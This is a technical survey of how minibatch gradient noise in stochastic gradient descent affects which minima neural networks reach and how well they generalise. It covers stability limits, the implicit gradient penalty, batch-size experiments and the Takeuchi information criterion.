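The assumption that the noise is bell-shaped seems to matter less. *Revisiting the Noise Model of Stochastic Gradient Descent* reports further evidence that gradient noise has heavy tails. But in experiments by Li and colleagues, ordinary SGD reached a test accuracy of 89.4%, and full-batch gradient descent with added bell-shaped noise of the same covariance reached 89.3%. Without noise, gradient descent reached only 75.5%. The covariance of the noise evidently mattered a great deal in this setting, but the shape of its distribution hardly did. *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) suggests that the distribution in a single step has little influence because the weights respond to the sum of the noise over many steps.

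Another objection is that real networks sometimes leave a minimum within a few steps. In the diffusion model, the time needed to climb out grows exponentially with the height of the barrier around the minimum.

### Solutions where SGD can't stay

*How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning* (Wu, Ma and E, 2018) explains these fast escapes without requiring SGD to climb a barrier. Suppose a model has a single weight w and fits every example perfectly at w = 0. Near this solution, example i has loss ½aᵢw² and gradient aᵢw, where aᵢ is the curvature of that example's loss. Every gradient is zero at w = 0, so SGD stays there if it lands there exactly. In practice it will be slightly off, and it converges to the solution if that distance shrinks or escapes if it grows.

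A step with a batch whose average curvature is a_B changes w to (1 − ηa_B)w. Let a be the mean curvature over all examples and s its standard deviation. When N is large, a_B has mean a and variance s²/B. The average of a squared quantity is its squared mean plus its variance, so each step multiplies the average of w² by

(1 − ηa)² + η²s²/B

The solution is stable if this factor is at most 1. For full-batch gradient descent, the second term disappears and the condition is only a ≤ 2/η. With η = 0.1 and a = 10, the first term is zero, so the largest stable spread s is √B/η, which is 10 for a batch size of 1 and 100 for a batch size of 100.

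If η and a stay the same but three-quarters of the examples have curvature 0 and the rest have curvature 40, the spread s is 17.3. Full-batch gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − 0.1 × 10 = 0 and reaches the solution in one step. SGD with single examples leaves w unchanged three times out of four and otherwise multiplies it by −3, so the average of w² triples at every step. With batches of four, the average of w² is multiplied by 0.75 at every step, so the solution is stable.

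The average of w² can mislead, because a few extreme runs may dominate it. If half the examples have curvature 9 and half have 25, single-example steps with η = 0.1 multiply w by 0.1 or −1.5. The average of w² grows by 13% per step, yet a typical pair of steps shrinks w to 15% of its size, so almost every run converges. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that the long-run average of the logarithm of the growth factor must be negative, a condition that handles this case correctly. By that standard, Wu and colleagues' condition is too strict.

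For a network with many weights, they used the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian for a and a similar matrix measure for s. They then derived two limits that a solution should satisfy, a ≤ 2/η and s ≤ √B/η, where η is the learning rate and B is the batch size. In one experiment, they trained a network on pictures of clothing, some with random labels, using full-batch gradient descent with η = 0.1. Its solution had a = 19.9, just inside the limit of 20, and s = 51.7. They then switched to SGD with the same learning rate. With batches of 4, the limit on s is 20, and SGD left the solution within a few steps and reached a final test accuracy of 72.4%. With batches of 100, the limit is 100, and SGD stayed at the solution, with a final test accuracy of 70.9%.

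The result for batches of 100 agrees with the simple limits but not with the full one-dimensional condition, which gives about 1.2 for these values and predicts an escape, so the one-weight calculation is only a rough guide to a network with 900,000 weights. The theory also assumes that each example's loss is approximately quadratic near the minimum. This is reasonable for squared error but not for cross-entropy, whose curvature approaches zero as the fit becomes perfect.

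A small batch limits s, not the sharpness a. Wu and colleagues found that s and a were roughly proportional in trained networks, which would explain why small batches led to flatter solutions, but their theory didn't require this proportionality.

For squared error, later theory links batch size directly to sharpness. Near a perfect fit, the gradient noise is strongest in the directions of highest curvature, and its per-example covariance C is roughly 2LH, where L is the loss and H is the Hessian. With learning rate η and batch size B, the noise in a single step adds η²tr(HC)/(2B) to the average loss. This is about η²‖H‖²L/B, where ‖H‖² is the sum of the squared curvatures. If this increase exceeds L, the loss must grow. A stable solution therefore needs ‖H‖ to be no more than about √B/η, regardless of the number of weights or training examples. Above this limit, SGD escapes the solution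 exponentially fast.

Wu and Su (2023), in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found a related limit on the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures. For a solution to be stable under SGD with batches of one example, this sum must be no more than 2/η, whereas full-batch gradient descent applies that limit only to the largest curvature. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20, so a solution with 1,000 directions of curvature 1 is stable for full-batch gradient descent, but the sum of its curvatures is fifty times too large for single-example SGD.

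These results all concern which solutions SGD can reach, and none proves that a reachable solution generalises well. Wu and colleagues constructed an example in which a flatter solution does worse on test data.

### The implicit gradient penalty

In *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) started with the effect of step size. Gradient flow adjusts its direction continuously, while gradient descent keeps the same direction for a whole step. Let G be the gradient of the loss L, and H its Hessian. Over a time η, gradient flow moves the weights by −ηG + (η²/2)HG, ignoring smaller terms, while gradient descent moves them by −ηG. The difference is −(η²/2)HG, which equals −(η²/4) times the gradient of ‖G‖². To this accuracy, gradient descent on L follows the same path as gradient flow on L + (η/4)‖G‖².

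SGD takes many steps per epoch, and each one changes the gradients of the batches that follow. For m batches with gradients Gⱼ and Hessians Hⱼ, one epoch moves the weights by

−mηG + η² Σ HⱼGₖ

where the sum covers every pair in which batch k comes before batch j. Every order of the batches has a reverse, so averaging over all orders counts each pair half the time. The sum becomes ½(m²HG − Σ HⱼGⱼ). Gradient flow over the same time has the m²HG part but not the second one, which is there because no batch follows itself. The leftover terms HⱼGⱼ are half the gradients of ‖Gⱼ‖², so SGD behaves on average as if it penalised the squared lengths of the batch gradients. Averaging over the ways of dividing the examples into batches gives the modified loss

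L + (η/4)‖G‖² + ((N−B)/(N−1)) · η tr(C)/(4B)

When N is much larger than B, the last term is η tr(C)/(4B). With η = 0.1, B = 32 and tr(C) = 128, it adds 0.1 to the loss.

The effect appears in a training set of two examples with curvatures 0 and 20, using η = 0.01, a batch size of 1 and a starting weight of 1. After one epoch, the weight is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, whichever example comes first. If both curvatures are 10 instead, the average loss is the same but the two gradients are always equal, and the weight ends at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The weight moves further towards zero in the first case, and the gradient variance is lower there. The modified loss predicts final weights of 0.803 and 0.811.

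The effect depends on using each example exactly once per epoch. If SGD drew the two examples independently, the weight in the first case would end at 1, 0.8 or 0.64, with an average of 0.81, the same as when the gradients are equal. At this level of accuracy, the average path would have no variance penalty, but runs would vary randomly. The diffusion model assumes independent draws, so the two theories describe different effects of the same batches.

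The derivation assumes that ηN/B is small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation. ηN/B is 156 for the settings used earlier, a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 32 from 50,000 examples. The neglected terms could therefore be large, so the case for the penalty depends on experiments. In one experiment, Smith and colleagues added the penalty to the loss explicitly and trained with a very small learning rate, which makes the implicit penalty negligible. Test accuracy rose, and the best strength for the explicit penalty, 1/64, was also the best learning rate without the explicit penalty.

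If the explanation is right, a larger η/B should produce networks with a smaller gradient variance tr(C). *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Lan, Schäfer and Liu, 2025) explains why this might help on new data by comparing SGD with the bootstrap, a statistical method that estimates how much a result depends on the particular sample by drawing new samples from the existing data. SGD's batches are also samples from the existing data, and if their gradients differ greatly, a different training set would probably have led to a different solution. Under assumptions that include a nearly zero final gradient, the paper shows that the expected generalisation gap is approximately half the trace of the product of H and a matrix that measures how far the final weights move when one training example changes. It bounds this quantity by two terms, and the implicit penalty reduces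 an estimate of one of them.

They illustrated the idea with a two-dimensional training loss in which chance in the sampling had created a misleading minimum, deeper and broader than the good one. SGD settled in the good minimum, where the gradient variance was lower. Its average test loss was 5.3, compared with 11 or more for full-batch gradient descent, with or without added noise that didn't depend on the data. A preference for broad minima can't explain this result, but a constructed example gives little evidence of how often real networks face such a choice.

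### Is η/B all that matters?

Under the diffusion model, doubling both the learning rate η and the batch size B should change only the number of steps, and halving B should have the same effect as doubling η.

The stability condition agrees only when the learning rate is small. Expanding it and dividing by ηa gives

ηa + (η/B)(s²/a) ≤ 2

The first term depends on η alone, and the second depends on η/B. With η = 0.1, B = 1, a = 10 and s = 10, both terms equal 1 and the solution is just stable. Doubling both η and B raises the first term to 2 and makes the solution unstable. A diffusion model in which the noise grows with distance from the solution gives the same condition without the term ηa. The two accounts therefore agree when ηa is well below 2, and they differ because of the size of the steps.

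The implicit penalty also has a variance part, which scales with η/B, and a full-gradient part, which scales with η alone. For tr(C) = 128, ‖G‖² = 1, η = 0.1 and B = 32, the variance part is 0.1 and the full-gradient part is 0.025. Doubling both η and B leaves the variance part at 0.1 but raises the full-gradient part to 0.05. The ratio η/B is therefore a good guide to the penalty only while the batch size is well below the gradient noise scale, which is 128 in this example.

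Smith and colleagues ran an experiment to separate the penalty from the temperature. On each batch, they took n small steps with a combined length of η before moving to the next. In the limit of small steps, this has the same diffusion as ordinary SGD, but the implicit penalty is n times weaker. With the learning rate tuned for each n, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.5% for ordinary SGD to 88.8% for n = 16. They concluded that the benefit came from the finite steps, not the temperature.

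The simulations of Li and colleagues suggest the opposite, since moving towards the continuous diffusion left test accuracy unchanged in standard settings. They test the diffusion model more directly, because their method converges to the diffusion at the learning rate actually used, whereas repeated steps on one batch match it only as η approaches zero. Still, the drop to 88.8% shows that two methods with the same η/B can generalise quite differently.

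These results are for SGD. For adaptive optimisers such as Adam, *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) derives a square-root rule, under which the learning rate should only double when the batch size quadruples. This rule keeps η/√B constant, so comparing Adam-trained networks by η/B would misjudge how noisy their training was.

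## Does changing the noise change how well networks generalise?

Minibatch noise has a covariance of about C/B, so the simplest way to change it is to change the batch size B. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues did this in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), using six networks for image and speech recognition. They trained each network with batches of 256 examples and again with batches containing a tenth of the training set (5,000 images for CIFAR-10). For both batch sizes, they used Adam, started from five random initialisations and trained until the training loss stopped improving.

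All six networks that Keskar and colleagues trained did better on test data with small batches, by between 0.2 and 5.3 percentage points. A deep network on CIFAR-10 reached 89.2% test accuracy with small batches and 87.3% with large ones, although both versions got 99.99% of the training images right. The large-batch solutions were also much sharper, as measured by the highest training loss found in a tiny box around each solution. For the deep CIFAR-10 network, the loss rose by about 0.09 around the small-batch solution and by about 9 around the large-batch one.

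Keskar et al. (2017) concluded that gradient noise pushes the weights out of sharp regions of the loss, and that large batches don't produce enough noise to do this. Of the six networks they tested, the speech network is weak evidence for the claim, because its large-batch version was less accurate on the training data (98.4% against 99.99%) as well as on the test data. In the other five networks, the small-batch and large-batch training accuracies differed by less than half a percentage point.

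### What else changes with the batch size?

Increasing the batch size from 128 to 4,096 makes the variance of the minibatch noise 32 times smaller, but it also cuts the number of updates per epoch on CIFAR-10 from about 390 to 12. With so few updates, the network may end with a higher training loss, and some of the lost test accuracy may come from a poorer fit to the training data. The best learning rate also changes with batch size, so a comparison at a single learning rate favours whichever batch size that rate suits.

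Tuning effort is harder to equalise. Researchers have spent years finding settings that work well with small batches, and large-batch training may be more sensitive to poor settings, as *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) found for language models.

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, removed some of these differences one at a time. Their main example was a 44-layer network on CIFAR-10, which reached 92.8% accuracy with batches of 128 and 86.1% with batches of 4,096. Multiplying the learning rate by √32 raised the large-batch result to 89.3%. Making batch normalisation use groups of 128 examples, whatever the batch size, raised it further to 90.5%. Finally, they trained for 32 times as many epochs, so that the large-batch network had as many updates as the small-batch one, and accuracy rose to 93.1%. With the same changes, five of their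 six networks for small images exceeded their small-batch results, and the sixth was 0.1 points below.

Hoffer and colleagues concluded that networks trained with large batches had generalised badly because they received few updates, not because of the batch size itself. They observed that the weights' distance from their starting point grew only logarithmically with the number of updates, so a network might need a very long time to reach a broad minimum. They also found that continuing to train at a high learning rate improved the final accuracy even after the validation error had stopped falling.

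But the final comparison can't show that noise is unimportant, because it matched both the number of updates and the noise in each one. The noise in one update has covariance η²C/B, so multiplying η by √32 exactly offsets a batch 32 times larger. The comparison does count against the ratio η/B as a complete description of how noise affects generalisation, because this ratio was 5.7 times lower in the large-batch runs and accuracy was no worse.

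### Equal epochs and equal updates

Shallue and colleagues argued in 2018 that much of the apparent benefit of small batches came from poorly tuned learning rates and unequal numbers of updates. Smith, Elsen and De addressed this criticism in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They tuned the learning rate separately for every batch size, trained 15 networks at each learning rate and averaged the results of the best 12. They always applied batch normalisation over groups of 64 examples.

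The main network was a Wide-ResNet, a common image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. With 200 epochs of training at each batch size, SGD without momentum reached the same test accuracy for all batch sizes up to about 512. Over this range, the best learning rate was proportional to the batch size, as expected if test accuracy depends on their ratio, η/B. For larger batches, the best learning rate stopped rising and test accuracy fell. The training loss also got worse, so this part of the experiment doesn't show whether the lack of noise harmed generalisation.

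So they also gave every batch size the same number of updates, 9,765. The table shows some of the results. The fourth column is the learning rate that gave the best test accuracy, adjusted for momentum and divided by the batch size.

| Batch size | Epochs | Final training loss | η/B | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | 0.232 | 0.016 | 93.5% |
| 1,024 | 200 | 0.107 | 0.008 | 94.5% |
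| 2,048 | 400 | 0.058 | 0.004 | 94.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,600 | 0.017 | 0.0005 | 94.6% |
| 16,384 | 3,200 | 0.019 | 0.002 | 92.5% |
| 32,768 | 6,400 | 0.039 | 0.001 | 89.9% |

Test accuracy first rises with the batch size, because a network that sees more data in each update fits the training set better. It then falls sharply. Poor fitting can't explain the fall, because the networks with the largest batches still have a lower training loss than the most accurate network. Overfitting from thousands of passes through the data doesn't seem to explain it either, because Smith, Elsen and De found that networks trained with batches of 16,384 didn't do better with fewer updates.

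They regard the fall as strong evidence that minibatch noise improves generalisation. It is good evidence that very large batches can harm generalisation even with careful tuning, but the learning rates make the role of noise less clear. Between batch sizes of 8,192 and 16,384, η/B rises fourfold, yet accuracy falls by two points. Either the ratio is a poor measure of the noise when the steps are this large, or something besides the noise contributed to the fall.

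Larger batches also led to worse generalisation in other networks, though the size of the effect varied. The test accuracy of a larger Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, fell from 80.2% with batches of 2,048 to 78.1% with batches of 8,192, even though its training loss fell from 0.132 to 0.045. For a network that compresses and reconstructs handwritten digits, increasing the batch size from 64 to 4,096 raised the test error by only about 2%.

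In another experiment, Smith, Elsen and De kept the batch size at 64 and trained the first Wide-ResNet for between 50 and 6,400 epochs. As training got longer, the learning rate that gave the lowest training loss fell by a factor of 16, but the one that gave the best test accuracy only halved. Networks trained for a long time still benefited from large, noisy steps. When the initial and final learning rates were tuned separately, the best values for test accuracy were higher at the start and lower at the end than the best values for training loss. This suggests that the benefit arises early in training. Because a larger learning rate increases both the noise and the step size, the experiment can't separate their effects.

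### Recent replications

Johannsen repeated the basic comparison in 2026 with a small network of about 814,000 weights and no explicit regularisation. After 80 epochs on CIFAR-10, every version trained with SGD classified all its training images correctly, so any difference in their generalisation gaps comes from test accuracy. Test accuracy fell from 85.5% with batches of 32 to 83.3% with batches of 2,048.

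Between batch sizes of 128 and 1,024, Johannsen raised the learning rate in proportion to batch size, so η/B stayed the same, and accuracy fell by about half a point, from 84.7% to 84.2%. At batch sizes of 32 and 64, η/B was higher and accuracy rose to about 85.5%. At 2,048, η/B was lower and accuracy dropped by another 0.9 points. Most of the change in accuracy came where η/B changed, as the first hypothesis predicts. But the number of updates also differed greatly, from about 125,000 with the smallest batches to about 2,000 with the largest.

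Johannsen also tried full-batch gradient descent, which classified only 36.7% of the training images correctly. It makes one update per epoch, so with only 80 updates in 80 epochs it had barely begun to fit the data, and the comparison has little to do with noise.

Fan and colleagues found the same trend on handwritten digits. With the training set fixed, larger batches led to sharper solutions and lower test accuracy. But the link between flatness and accuracy reversed when they compared networks trained on different amounts of data.

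For adaptive optimisers, *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (2025) combines theory with experiments on two-layer image networks. Adam and AdamW generalised well with small batches but fitted noise in the images with large ones, even with a penalty on large weights. The paper notes that some modern vision networks succeed with large batches despite this prediction, and suggests that architecture and normalisation may explain why.

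### Training without minibatch noise

If noise were essential, full-batch gradient descent should not be able to match SGD, however well it is tuned. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) looked for a counterexample in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with random flips and crops of the images. Their SGD baseline used batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.1, and ran for 300 epochs. They then computed every gradient over all 50,000 images and changed the training procedure step by step. Each row of the table from the third onwards adds one change to the row above.

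| Training procedure | Updates | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, otherwise the same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, with a new learning rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty, in blocks of 128 | 3,000 | 94.70% |
| Doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Gradient penalty in blocks of 32 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

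The first two changes solved optimisation problems. The new schedule raised the learning rate to 0.4 over 400 updates and then lowered it gradually, but the training loss still jumped sometimes. Gradient clipping limits how far the weights can move in one update by shortening any gradient above a chosen length, here 0.25, without changing its direction. With clipping, the final training loss was 0.0017, the same as for SGD, but test accuracy was still almost two points lower, so the remaining difference was in generalisation.

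Geiping and colleagues closed the generalisation gap between full-batch training and SGD by adding SGD's implicit penalty to the loss explicitly. They divided the training images into fixed blocks and penalised the squared length of each block's gradient, which discourages gradient variance more strongly when the blocks are small. To avoid computing second derivatives, they took a small step along each block's gradient, computed the gradient again and used the difference between the two gradients.

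The table understates the penalty's effect because of the order in which it lists the changes. Doubling the learning rate slightly lowered accuracy without the penalty, from 93.85% to 93.75%, but raised it to 95.54% with the penalty. At the higher learning rate, the penalty therefore raised accuracy by 1.8 points, while the training loss hardly changed. When Geiping and colleagues added the penalty to ordinary SGD, accuracy rose only from 95.70% to 95.81%, as one would expect if SGD's minibatches already had much the same effect.

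The procedure also worked on other networks with almost no further tuning. On two larger ResNets and a DenseNet, full-batch training with the penalty slightly outperformed SGD. On VGG-16, it came within about half a point of SGD after an adjustment to the clipping.

The random flips and crops still made the gradient vary from one update to the next. To remove this noise, Geiping and colleagues made ten altered copies of every image in advance and trained on the fixed, enlarged set. The full-batch network reached 95.11%, and SGD 95.20% on the same images. Without any altered images, the full-batch network reached 89.2%, compared with 84.3% for SGD at its usual learning rate and 90.1% at twice that rate. Doubling SGD's learning rate reversed the ranking, which shows how much these comparisons depend on tuning.

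The experiments show that a network trained without minibatch noise can generalise as well as one trained with SGD. They don't show that the noise has no effect, because full-batch training needed ten times as many passes through the data, gradient clipping, and a penalty based on the theory of how minibatches affect training. The results therefore fit the view that noise helps by discouraging gradient variance, and that other methods can provide the same benefit.

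Ranking networks by minibatch noise would put the final full-batch network far below the SGD baseline, although their accuracies are practically equal. So even if η/B ranks networks well within one training procedure, it isn't reliable for comparing networks trained in different ways.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Geiping and colleagues separated the effect of minibatches from that of randomness. They trained with SGD on the same batches in the same order in every epoch, so nothing was random after the initial division into batches. Accuracy fell only from 95.70% to 95.25%. When they replaced batch normalisation with a version that doesn't depend on the batch, accuracy was 94.55% with reshuffling and 94.44% without, a difference within the variation between runs. The benefit evidently comes from taking steps on small batches, and reshuffling the data adds little.

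### Putting artificial noise back

Researchers can also add noise to large-batch training, and the effect depends on the form of the noise. Geiping and colleagues added simple random noise to full-batch training with the original 300 updates. Accuracy was 75.4% without the added noise. One version of the noise reduced it to 61.4%, and another, which scaled the noise with the gradient, raised it to 79.3%. Both results were well below SGD's accuracy, but no kind of noise was likely to match SGD with so few updates.

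Wu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD*, asked which properties of minibatch noise the artificial noise has to share. They described the gradient of a batch of B examples as a weighted sum of all N per-example gradients, with weight 1/B for examples in the batch and 0 for the rest. Other random weights can produce noise with the same covariance. One way to generate them is to draw an independent random number with variance 1 for each example, subtract the average of these numbers, divide by √(BN) and add 1/N. For the four gradients used earlier, 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a batch size of 2, this noise has variance 20/8 = 2.5, the same as for batches drawn with replacement.

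This method can change the distribution of the noise while keeping its size and direction, because the random numbers can come from a bell curve, a coin toss or another distribution. Wu, Hu and colleagues found that noise from other distributions also improved generalisation, provided that its covariance was suitable. For linear regression, they proved that large-batch training with such noise has the same upper bound on its test error as small-batch SGD. Li and colleagues' experiments with bell-shaped noise are consistent with these results. Hoffer and colleagues had earlier multiplied each example's gradient by a random number with mean 1, and found that this worked about as well for large batches as raising the learning rate.

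These experiments support the first hypothesis most directly, because they change the noise without changing the batch size. They also show that the amount of noise alone doesn't predict its effect, because its covariance matters too.

Noise that is equal in all directions can still help if it enters the weights instead of the gradient. In *Simplicity Suffices for Parameter Noise Injection in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Leblanc, Lebel and colleagues (2026) perturbed the weights at random before computing each gradient, then applied the update to the unperturbed weights. This reduced the average test error over five runs from 69.9% to 62.4% for a small image network on CIFAR-100. The gain was largest at a moderate noise level and when every example had its own perturbation. A single perturbation shared by the whole batch gave an error of 65.1% at best. The method hardly helped on two text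 classification tasks, where the error fell from 8.43% to 8.37% for news topics and from 11.10% to 11.04% for film reviews.

The gain on images probably has little to do with noise in the updates. Leblanc and colleagues also averaged the gradients from up to 128 perturbations per example, which removes most of the added randomness. The error was similar, at 62.6% with 128 perturbations and 61.9% with one. Averaging leaves a smoother loss, which is the mean of the training loss over nearby weights. For small perturbations with variance σ² in each weight, this mean is about L + ½σ² tr(H), which penalises sharpness directly. The network was also weak to begin with. The Wide-ResNet of Smith, Elsen and De had an error of about 20% on the same images, and a stronger network might gain much less.

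### Gradient variance and the escape from poor solutions

In a two-dimensional example by Lan and colleagues, SGD settled in the minimum with the lower gradient variance. The example used a population of 30 simple functions that all had a minimum at the same point, and each had a second minimum or a maximum somewhere else. The training loss was the average of 30 functions drawn from this population with replacement, so some of the other minima could become deep by chance.

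SGD didn't have an advantage from every starting point in this example. Lan and colleagues chose one starting point to illustrate a failure, and SGD also ended at a poor solution from there.

They then penalised gradient variance explicitly. One penalty was tr(C) itself, and the other was the squared distance between the current example's gradient and the full gradient, which also averages to tr(C) over the training set. They tested both on a regression model with 40 training examples and 100 inputs, only five of which mattered. At most strengths, the penalties gave a lower test loss than plain SGD. The lowest test loss with both penalties was 14% below the lowest with tr(C) alone.

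For an image network trained on pictures of clothing, they used a version of the second penalty that needed less computation, the squared length of the batch gradient. It lowered the test loss compared with SGD and a tuned penalty on large weights, but made training take 2.2 times as long. Geiping and colleagues had found almost no benefit from adding a similar penalty to SGD. The learning rate may explain the difference, because SGD's implicit penalty is proportional to it. In Lan and colleagues' experiments, strong explicit penalties helped most when the learning rate was small, and risked doing harm when it was large.

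## Why might large gradient variance signal poor generalisation?

The second hypothesis draws on classical statistics. In 1976, Kei Takeuchi worked out how much worse a fitted model should do on new data than on its training data. His formula, the Takeuchi information criterion, includes the gradient covariance C, and greater variance leads to a larger predicted gap, all else being equal.

### The Takeuchi criterion

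The expected loss is the average loss over the distribution of possible data. Let w* be the weights that minimise it, and ŵ the weights that minimise the training loss. Because the training examples are a random sample, ŵ differs from w*, and the generalisation gap depends on the distance between them.

At w*, the average gradient over the whole distribution is zero. The average over N training examples, g, is usually not quite zero. Its covariance is C/N, just as the noise in a batch of B examples has covariance C/B. If the training loss is roughly a quadratic bowl with Hessian H, its minimum is at

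ŵ ≈ w* − H⁻¹g

Moving from w* to ŵ lowers the training loss by ½gᵀH⁻¹g. The expected loss has nearly the same curvature but its minimum is at w*, so the move raises it by about the same amount. At w* the two losses are equal on average. The gap at ŵ is therefore about gᵀH⁻¹g, and averaging over possible training sets gives

expected gap ≈ tr(H⁻¹C)/N

The training set is in effect one large batch, and the generalisation gap comes from the noise in that batch. The gap here is a difference in loss, not error rate, and C and H are both averages over the whole distribution.

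*On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization* (Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the two matrices with the example of estimating a mean. Suppose a quantity x has variance 4, and a model with one weight w has loss ½(w − x)². The gradient is w − x, so its variance is 4, and the curvature is 1. With 100 training examples, the formula gives a gap of 4/100 = 0.04.

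A direct calculation gives the same result. The weight that minimises the training loss is the sample mean, whose average squared distance from the true mean is 0.04. The loss on new data averages ½(4 + 0.04) = 2.02. The training loss averages ½ × 4 × 99/100 = 1.98, because the sample mean lies slightly closer to the training examples than the true mean does.

If x had variance 16, the generalisation gap would be 0.16 but the curvature would still be 1. Thomas and colleagues conclude that sharpness alone must sometimes fail to predict the gap, because it doesn't reflect how much the data vary. Gradient variance predicts the gap perfectly in this comparison.

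Rescaling a weight changes the gradient variance but not the model's predictions, so a larger variance doesn't always mean a larger generalisation gap. Replacing w with 10u makes the gradient ten times larger. This raises the gradient variance from 4 to 400 and the curvature from 1 to 100, so the gap is still 400/(100 × 100) = 0.04. Raw gradient variance therefore can't be a universal predictor of generalisation, although it could still rank networks with the same architecture if their weights have similar scales.

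The formula can predict far too large a gap for neural networks. If a model's predicted probabilities are exactly right, C equals H and the predicted gap is d/N, where d is the number of weights. For a million weights and 50,000 images, this is 20. A gap that large isn't credible, since a network that gives ten classes equal probabilities has a loss of 2.3.

The derivation assumes a single minimum and an invertible Hessian. Networks have many equivalent minima, because units in the same layer can swap places without changing the output. Most eigenvalues of their Hessians are also close to zero, and these dominate H⁻¹. For example, a direction with a gradient variance of 0.0001 adds 100 to the trace if its curvature is 0.000001.

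### Tests of the criterion on networks

Thomas and colleagues dealt with near-zero eigenvalues by ignoring directions whose curvature was below a set fraction of the largest. They shrank their images to 7 by 7 grey pixels to make exact calculations possible. They trained five small classifiers on three image collections, varying the learning rate, batch size and amount of training data. Across these settings, the criterion matched the generalisation gap closely, and much better than the trace of the Hessian.

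They measured both matrices on test images, using the correct labels. The result supports the theory, which concerns averages over the whole distribution. But it doesn't provide a practical predictor, because anyone with labelled test images can measure the generalisation gap directly. Training images are a poor substitute, because their gradients shrink as the fit improves, even if the network does badly on new images.

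For larger networks, Thomas and colleagues proposed the ratio tr(C)/tr(F), which doesn't require inverting a matrix. F is the Fisher matrix, which resembles C but uses labels drawn from the network's own predicted probabilities instead of the correct labels. In classifiers, F is usually close to H. In their tests, the ratio worked best when the gap was large and tended to overestimate small gaps.

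Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, tested this ratio on more than 5,000 networks, covering 15 combinations of architecture and image dataset. The exact criterion would have needed over 200 terabytes of memory even for ResNet-8, a small image classifier. They argue that the criterion should apply to very wide networks, because their outputs change almost linearly with the weights during training, which restores a single minimum. They used the number of weights per training example as a rough guide to whether a network was in this regime.

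The table shows some of their results. Here, Kendall's τ measures the rank correlation between the ratio and the gap in loss, on a scale from −1 to 1. Skip connections are shortcuts that carry a signal past a layer.

| Network | Images | Weights per example | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers | Tiny digits | 0.02 | −0.44 |
| Three linear layers with skip connections | Tiny digits | 0.02 | 0.80 |
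| Six layers | Digits | 2.5 | 0.71 |
| ResNet-8 | CIFAR-10 | 123 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-8 | CIFAR-100 | 123 | 0.86 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 3,358 | 0.73 |

The correlation was strong in most of the larger networks, as the theory predicts. The explanation is less certain, because the small networks were also trained on different images, and one of them did very well despite having few weights. None of the networks used batch normalisation or data augmentation, both of which are common in practice.

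In the larger networks, tr(C) alone did not correlate with the generalisation gap, and neither did tr(F) or tr(H). This is direct evidence against using raw gradient variance to predict generalisation, at least for networks like these.

Naganuma and colleagues estimated the ratio on held-out validation images. Confident mistakes on held-out images raise both the ratio and the test loss, which makes the strong correlations less surprising. Suppose a two-class classifier always gives its chosen class a probability of 0.99. The squared gradient with respect to its output is 0.01² = 0.0001 when it is right and 0.99² = 0.98 when it is wrong. If it is right 99% of the time, these average 0.0099. The Fisher value is 0.99 × 0.01, also 0.0099, so the ratio is 1. If it is right only 90% of the time, the ratio is about 10.

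Differences in training progress may have strengthened the correlation too. Naganuma and colleagues trained ResNet-8 for a fixed number of steps at learning rates from 0.000001 to 10. A network with a very low learning rate would barely have started to learn, which alone would make its generalisation gap small.

They also used the criterion to drop weak candidates while tuning ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10. This search kept the best candidate, whereas a search based on validation loss ended with the third best. This was a single tuning problem, and the criterion relied on validation data.

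### When does gradient variance reflect sharpness?

Another argument for the second hypothesis relies on flatness. If C is proportional to H, gradient variance measures sharpness without second derivatives, and it should predict the gap about as well as sharpness does. Jiang and colleagues interpreted their finding this way.

For squared error, C is proportional to H if the model is linear in its weights and its errors have the same variance σ² for every input. Each example's gradient is then its error multiplied by a vector z that depends on the input, and the example's curvature is zzᵀ. Averaging the squared gradients gives C = σ²H.

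Suppose a classifier with two classes predicts probability p for the first. The gradient is (p − y)z, where y is 1 for the first class and 0 for the second, and the curvature is p(1 − p)zzᵀ. If the label really is 1 with probability p, the average of (p − y)² is also p(1 − p), so C equals H.

But training labels are fixed. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the probabilities can match them only if the network gives every correct label a probability of exactly 1. With cross-entropy, this would require infinitely large weights. Even when the fit is good, the squared gradient and the curvature differ. If the network gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, the squared gradient is 0.01 and the curvature 0.09, leaving out the factor zzᵀ. At a probability of 0.99, they are 0.0001 and 0.0099, so the squared gradient has fallen a hundredfold but the curvature only about ninefold. Gradient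 variance therefore exaggerates differences in sharpness between networks that fit their training data to different degrees.

The flatness argument is also in tension with the Takeuchi criterion. If C = σ²H, then tr(H⁻¹C) = σ²d, and the predicted gap is σ²d/N however sharp the solution is. So when gradient variance is proportional to sharpness, the criterion gives no reason to expect either to predict generalisation. The flatness argument needs separate evidence that flat solutions generalise better, and that evidence is mixed.

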